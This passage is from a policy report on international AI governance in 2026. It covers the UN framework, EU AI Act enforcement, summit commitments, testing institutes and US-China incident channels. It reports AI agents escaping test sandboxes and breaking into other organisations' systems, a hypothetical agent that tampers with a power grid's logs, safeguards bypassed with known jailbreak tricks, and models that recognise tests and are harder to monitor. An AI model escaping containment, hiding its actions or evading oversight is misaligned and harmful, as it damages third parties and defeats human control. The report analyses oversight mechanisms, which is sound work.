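At the end of the summit he was more cautious, telling reporters that the hosts were calling on states "to begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. States could satisfy this request by holding a meeting, while the earlier one would require them to finish a text by about November 2027.

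The framework would have six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries in applying all of this. Independent evaluation and oversight goes furthest into frontier development, but Guterres did not specify who the evaluators would be, whether they could delay a release, or what would happen if a company refused them access.

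The framework would give each country a structure for building its own safety institutions. Gill has said that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres also told the summit that he wanted comparable assessments, common terms and lessons from serious incidents, not a single model for all countries. A developer might then run one set of tests whose results several governments could understand. The plan is more modest than a global inspectorate and closer to what Kratsios said he wanted from the UN. The United States might therefore accept parts of it, though "independent oversight" would be the hardest part to accept.

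Gill also argued before the summit that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). This wider scope makes sense because most countries will first encounter AI as a product. But it could make a one-year deadline harder to keep, because states would have to agree on hospital software, language gaps and frontier training together. They could also fill a framework with the easier subjects.

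The summit produced no agreement between states. The hosts' final declaration was a political appeal with no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, which found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The UN had expected a senior US diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right to switch off an AI system in an emergency to be a condition of buying it. She also said a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The switch would give a small state like Barbados some direct control over products used there. It would not stop an agent operating from computers abroad, and a company could decline to sell to such a small market. Companies would find it harder to refuse if many countries made the same demand together.

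Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 and said he would recommend to his successor that AI receive special attention, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The deadline has little force because the next Secretary-General can drop it and no UN body yet has a mandate to negotiate the framework. The second Dialogue in May 2027 is the most obvious place for states to discuss it, but the General Assembly would have to decide what happens next.

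### Which functions the UN performs

The UN performs two of the six functions of an international body fairly well for frontier development and contributes in a limited way to two more. The table shows the situation in early December 2026 for the three main stages before outsiders use a model.

| Function | Training | Evaluation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Yes: the Panel reports on capabilities and concentration of computing power | Yes: the Panel's brief covers agents that escaped tests | Partly: the Panel reports risks but cannot recommend checks |
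| Convene | Yes: the Dialogue and the Security Council | Yes: the same forums | Yes: the same forums |
| Agree principles | Weakly: resolution 78/265 | Weakly: it encourages testing | Weakly: it encourages reducing risks before deployment |
| Set technical standards | No standard for frontier training | Early, voluntary work on benchmarks at the ITU | No standard for when a model is safe to release |
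| Verify | No | No | No |
| Compel | No | No | No |

Giving the UN powers of verification and compulsion would take a new agreement, or a Security Council decision that neither the United States nor China vetoes. A system for sharing reports of serious incidents would be easier to add. Bengio, Altman, Amodei, the signatories of the Call and Guterres all asked for some version of it, and the United States agreed with China in September to exchange information about AI incidents even though it rejected global governance. A UN reporting system could start without inspectors or a power to stop training. It would still depend on national laws that require companies to report incidents to their own governments, which could then pass the reports to the UN.

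## Who sets conditions for testing and release across borders?

A developer that ignores the UN's advice on frontier models faces no penalty. The EU has more power, because it can demand documents from a developer, order it to withdraw a model and fine it. Other cross-border arrangements, including the AI summits, the network of testing institutes and the standards bodies, depend on companies and governments choosing to take part. Some of the promises companies made under these arrangements are now old enough to compare with what the companies did.

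### How a law on uses came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal would ban a few uses and sort the others by risk, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. Sorting by use only works if a system has an intended purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible purposes, and the proposal contained no duties for developers of such models.

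The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that omission hard to defend. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have had to document how the tool worked, even though much of that information was available only to the model's developer. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added duties for model providers before the Act entered into force in August 2024. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

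The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

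A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because a very large number of businesses use it. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
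- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act does not create a licensing system, so a company can release a model without asking the Commission first. If the company tested it badly, the AI Office may find out only once people are using it.

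A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write down how much risk they will accept, give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of its release and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

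### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The duties for models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now take four increasingly severe steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request documents and other information from the provider | 91 |
| Test | Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model or its source code | 92 |
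| Order | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Act reserves fines of up to 7% of turnover, the figure mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for banned uses such as social scoring. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

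The AI Office first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

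The harder cases concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered those of three organisations after a mistake left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, and voluntarily gave it documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

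According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator without the power to demand answers would have had to wait for the companies to publish them.

In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had taken only the first of the four steps against either company.

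That is not especially slow for a regulator building a case that a court may review. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes the more serious criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. When enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek.

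Insiders may therefore be among the AI Office's best sources. Engineers and contractors can report a model provider anonymously through a secure inbox, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. Members of the public can't use the general complaints tool to report breaches of model providers' duties.

### Does the Act apply to a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters that an exemption for research puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. The exemption seems to fit the Hugging Face intrusion well, because OpenAI had built the main model responsible for it only for internal research.

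The Commission can reasonably counter that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. In guidelines published in July 2025, it also took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and that providers must manage systemic risk from then on. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

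This argument is stronger for a model that later goes on sale than for one that never does. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest that a model used only inside a company can remain outside the rules if the company doesn't need it to provide a product and it doesn't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into someone's server may well affect their rights. A company that tests a model already on sale can't easily claim that the test took place before release. The Commission could therefore win a case about one of the summer's incidents and lose one about another.

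If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU could set conditions for release but would have little control over testing before release. Legislators could then amend the Act, which took more than three years to pass.

### What market access can and cannot reach

The EU can regulate OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, because OpenAI sells to Europeans. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it or cut off its access to a market of some 450 million people. Most large developers would rather comply than lose those customers.

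Some developers have withheld a product. In July 2024 Meta decided not to offer its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Those models were open-weight, so copies circulated freely elsewhere. Withholding a model loses the developer some revenue and deprives Europeans of a product, but it does not make the model safer for people in other countries.

The EU has even less influence over a company that never sells there, and the Act excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can penalise a company that refuses to provide documents or access, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. A recall order would do little once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights.

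The US government can also make enforcement riskier for the EU. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Such threats leave the Commission's legal powers unchanged, but member states that depend on American trade and defence may want it to use them sparingly.

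Country C, whose hospital bought the scan-reading product, might benefit from EU oversight if the developer uses the same improved model in every market. But C has no vote in the EU and no right to see what the developer told the AI Office.

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The voluntary arrangements include more countries but require much less of them. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration did not require anyone to test a model or delay its release. The most lasting result was a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

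The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, later twenty, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they could reduce it, and to publish a safety framework covering both before the following summit, in February 2025. If they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

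No other international text includes such a plain request for a developer to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether it had crossed them, and faced no penalty for being wrong. A company could keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

The companies' promise to publish their frameworks is the easiest to check. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had done so, which suggests that about eight of the twenty missed the deadline. SaferAI then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries that manage serious hazards. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI campaigns for stricter rules and chose the criteria, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that no company came close to 50%.

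Companies and their critics have also disagreed about what the commitments require. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing the safety information weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. There was no arbiter to decide between the two interpretations.

The commitments had more influence on lawmakers. Under both the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, frontier developers write a framework much like the one they promised in Seoul. California requires large developers to publish theirs. Signatories of the EU code give theirs to the AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Legislators found it easier to require a document that leading companies had already agreed to produce. The promise to stop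 has not become an international obligation in the same way.

The summits then turned to other subjects. The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the priorities participants set in Paris in February 2025, such as widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration and reducing AI's environmental impact. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries supported the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the statement did not do enough about national security. Britain's refusal is therefore not evidence that it wanted weaker rules on frontier models.

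In February 2026, 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with access, skills and economic benefits. Frontier developers made two new promises, to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages. These promises are useful, but they don't give developers a reason to delay a release.

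### What the testing institutes learned together

Governments that had set up AI safety institutes agreed at the Seoul summit to connect them in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. Members develop ways of testing models and compare results, but the network can't require a company to hand over a model or a government to act on the findings.

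Singapore's institute led one joint test of whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members presented it around the Paris summit in 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts were meant to draw out five kinds of harmful output, such as private information or help with violent crime. One group of prompts used tricks meant to get round a model's refusals. An AI model graded the answers, and people then checked the grades.

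In the tests, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and so did the reliability of the automatic grader. A developer that tests only in English can therefore release a model that refuses a request in English but grants it in another language, and the developer may not notice if it also relies on an AI grader.

The test was highly relevant to Kenya, whose institute would have struggled to cover ten languages alone. But it provided little evidence about the most dangerous abilities of the newest models. The institutes needed no permission for this test because it used open-weight models, which anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, they need an agreement with the developer, which individual governments have to arrange. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers focused on how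 to run such tests rather than on ranking the models.

The network's methods may still gain legal weight, because the EU's AI Office belongs to it. If the institutes agree on how to test an agent for hacking ability, the AI Office can use that method when it evaluates a model under Article 92. Companies would then have a good reason to run the same test first.

### The G7's reporting framework

The G7 took another approach, asking companies the same questions and publishing the answers. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework based on the code. Participating companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and involve outside testers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published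 answers by that April.

Companies choose whether to take part, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true, but buyers and regulators can compare them. If one developer describes outside testing in detail and another gives a vague answer, a hospital can ask the second why. Companies may also take care with public statements because a false one could break consumer or investor protection law in their home country.

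Governments have kept the framework going. In a 2026 text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 praised a revised version as a platform for making risk assessments and reports more consistent, and noted a large increase in companies' participation. But Tanner and colleagues found that the G7 leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process, although the leaders discussed incident sharing and had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The framework seems to be becoming routine work for ministries and the OECD, which may help it survive but makes leaders less likely to attach stronger duties to it.

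### The Paris Call of November 2026

After that summer's intrusions, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting with about 50 participants on 9 November 2026. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency considered it the first declaration to include companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments make that claim doubtful, but the Paris Call adds some things the companies had not promised in Seoul.

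Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating models, using the institutes' network. Evaluators would look at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each company could describe its tests in its own way.

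Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Cross-border liability would help in a case like the Medicare breach in Australia. All the signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation on such incidents.

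ABC Color's account of the Paris Call mentions no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, so the Call appears weaker than the Seoul text in this respect. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

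Six states signed the declaration at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of ten companies, which includes Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Global News also names Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, so the Trump administration was at least willing to listen.

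OpenAI's signature matters more than those of most of the governments because OpenAI controls models that outsiders want to test and could put the promise into effect without waiting for a law. The best early evidence that the promise is having an effect would be a published evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model by experts the company did not choose. Another statement of support from a country with no frontier developer would be much weaker evidence.

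### What a technical standard can settle

The Paris Call's public repository will be of little use if every laboratory tests differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in five. A laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time, while one that allows ten independent attempts will record at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Both results are correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the laboratories tested different models.

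Standards bodies try to prevent this kind of confusion. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, has a recommendation, F.748.44, on benchmarks for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. It covers what to measure, which test data to use, how to run the test and which software tools to use. In the hacking example, a laboratory that followed such a standard would have to state how many attempts it allowed.

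F.748.44 does not set a score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Engineers can agree on how to count successful attacks, but deciding how many are acceptable is a political question, and governments have not given the ITU the authority to answer it. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a customer writes them into a contract.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 with its partner for electrical standards, the IEC. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. The certificate is some evidence of good management, but a company can follow its procedures and still release a model with a dangerous ability it failed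 to find.

Both kinds of standard become much more powerful when a law refers to them. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard recognised by the Commission is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies often start from ISO texts, so an engineer on an ISO committee may influence what a developer has to do in Europe without any state signing a treaty.

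That also gives companies and governments a reason to compete over the drafting. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research institute launched an initiative to work with organisations around the world to pool testing methods and benchmarks for foundation models, according to Tanner and colleagues. If many countries adopt methods from one country's laboratories, that country's developers will know them best, though the methods could still be good. Technical committees are also among the few places where American and Chinese engineers can settle a narrow question about testing without their presidents having to agree on superintelligence.

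### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of the G7 countries is among them.

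The founding agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". But Xinhua's reports on the agreement mention no testing of frontier models, no conditions for releasing them and no power to inspect a developer. Chinese officials have mostly presented the organisation as a way to share technology and help poorer countries take part. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years.

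António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence makes it harder to describe WAICO simply as a rival to the UN, though China created it outside the UN system. Governments that want computing power or trained engineers may get more from WAICO than from the UN's unfunded proposals.

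WAICO could take up frontier safety later. China is the only founding member with several developers near the frontier, so common tests would mostly affect Chinese companies, and the other members would depend on Beijing to let them see the results. If China let them, that would be strong evidence that it wanted more than influence, and other governments would find it harder to refuse similar access to their own companies. Without American developers, though, tests through WAICO would cover only part of the frontier.

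### Britain's plans for the G20

The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, the forum of large economies, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. In his Security Council speech, the British foreign secretary set a more ambitious aim than previous summits had: "a single set of global principles and standards" to make AI development safe. He also wanted governments to have enough access to understand what AI companies are doing (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, Libnanews reports.

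The EU is likely to support this. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. European officials hoped that Democratic victories in the US midterm elections would make an agreement easier. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

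Congress can pass laws on American developers, but the president's representatives negotiate G20 texts, which are adopted by consensus. The Trump administration, which objects to global governance, could therefore block a strong text, and so could China. Britain would probably find it easier to get both to accept a common format for reporting test results than a rule on when to withhold a model. A G20 declaration would not be binding, so governments that wanted developers to use the format would still have to require it at home.

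## What do bilateral agreements cover?

The United States and China can make agreements with each other without waiting for the G20 or the UN. Between 2024 and 2026, their presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, announced a dialogue on AI, and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has published much about how any of this would work.

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

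American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. But the statement covers only the final decision. A president could still receive a warning of incoming missiles from an AI system and, with a few minutes to respond, might have little choice but to believe it. The two leaders also did not agree on any way to check compliance, or on anything about how companies train or test models.

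### What the two governments announced in September 2026

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry counts that week's discussion of AI as the dialogue's first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI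 dialogue*.

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published the outcome of Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September. The table uses the American wording quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese wording is the English version in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times).

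| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
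| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House stated that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports, but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. Trump uses the phrase simply as a new name for AI, so American officials are unlikely to take it in its usual sense, as AI far more capable than any human. If they did, the channel might cover very few incidents or none.

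More importantly, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or named anyone who would answer. Neither mentioned testing models before release.

### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

A week after the White House announced the channel, Bessent was still planning to propose a process for using it. He thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The two governments therefore seem to have agreed in September that a channel should exist, but left almost everything about how it would work for later.

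On 10 November, Bessent set a more ambitious aim for the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would deal directly with frontier development. If Chinese evaluators had found a reliable way to tell when a model recognises that it is being tested, for example, American developers could use it too. But the exchange alone would not oblige developers to use the methods, and Bessent had told Axios in October that the US government's reviews of models were voluntary.

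Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides agreed in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, though its scope and operation were still unclear. This commitment is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel.

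The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These rules differ, since a ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming drones would break the first but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither version appeared in a written statement. The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement did, but the public has only one side's account of it.

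As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. They may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. The two countries' new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry reported the meeting a day later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI is weak evidence that no session took place. There is also no public sign that anyone has used or tested the incident channel.

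The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. On 4 December Trump said he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026). The United States has reduced the summit's agenda and treated it as a backdrop for that meeting, according to sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new commitment from Miami is therefore more likely to be between the two presidents than among all the members. A published definition of an incident would be real progress, unlike another statement that humans should control AI, which would add little.

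### An agent in a power company's network

Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the control network of a power company in eastern China. Engineers there see commands arriving from rented American servers and find that someone has altered the logs. The power is still on, but Chinese officials must decide whether the United States is attacking them.

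The channel is meant for this case. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The channel would need at least four things to help them do so.

The simplest **definition of an incident** would be any case where an AI system enters a computer network without the network owner's permission. This covers the power company case but not the one Bessent described to Axios, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, because apparently nobody's network was broken into. The definition should also not depend on intent, because in the first hours neither government knows whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack, and they call each other to find out.

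Experts interviewed by VOA expect different thresholds for when one side must notify the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's threshold would require a call on Saturday morning, because nothing has failed yet.

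An early warning is more useful, since the power company could disconnect its controls before the agent does damage. But a low threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them carefully, and a rival would learn from each notice which laboratory had lost control of what. The governments could require immediate notice for an agreed list of targets, such as power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems, and report minor intrusions in a monthly summary.

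**Named contacts.** Bessent and He are economic officials and are unlikely to be monitoring server logs outside working hours. Triolo suggests using dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions. They would also need a quick way to reach the two presidents if an agent came near nuclear command systems. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the cable's route and the equipment at each end. But a hotline works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

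**Reporting duties on companies.** The US government can only pass on what it knows, and in the Medicare case the developer noticed nothing for weeks. California's fifteen-day reporting rule covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it may not cover an intrusion that hurts nobody. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, so the Chinese government would probably hear from the power company long before the US government heard from the developer. The first message on the channel could well be from Chinese officials asking whose agent this is, and American officials would need the authority to make the developer answer that day.

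China would also need a reason to believe the answer, because a spy agency would call a deliberate intrusion an accident too. The Americans could hand over the agent's logs and shut the agent down at an agreed time while Chinese engineers watched the commands stop. That wouldn't prove the intrusion was accidental, but a government running a real attack would be unlikely to expose its methods like this.

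The reverse case could be harder. Bessent's main worry is that powerful Chinese open-weight models can run anywhere without safeguards. If somebody in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, no Chinese company would have anything to report. The Chinese government could truthfully say it knew nothing, and the channel would do little except reassure Washington that Beijing was not responsible.

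### How the British and American institutes work together

Agreements between allies can cover much more of how models are developed. On 1 April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes would develop common tests, exchange staff and share information about models' capabilities and risks. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model.

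By the end of that year the institutes had gone beyond this plan. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development before the companies released them. The American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using publicly known tricks. Anthropic received the results before release, but neither institute had the power to make it delay.

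The memorandum did not create legal duties, so its success depended on trust and on companies being willing to hand over unreleased models. Both conditions are mostly missing between the United States and China. Even sharing test methods is sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are hardest. The two countries could more safely share how they isolate agents or how many attempts they allow in a hacking test. British and American testers could also sit together and compare what a particular model had done, but nothing in the US-China announcements would allow that.

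### Why two states might agree, and what others lose

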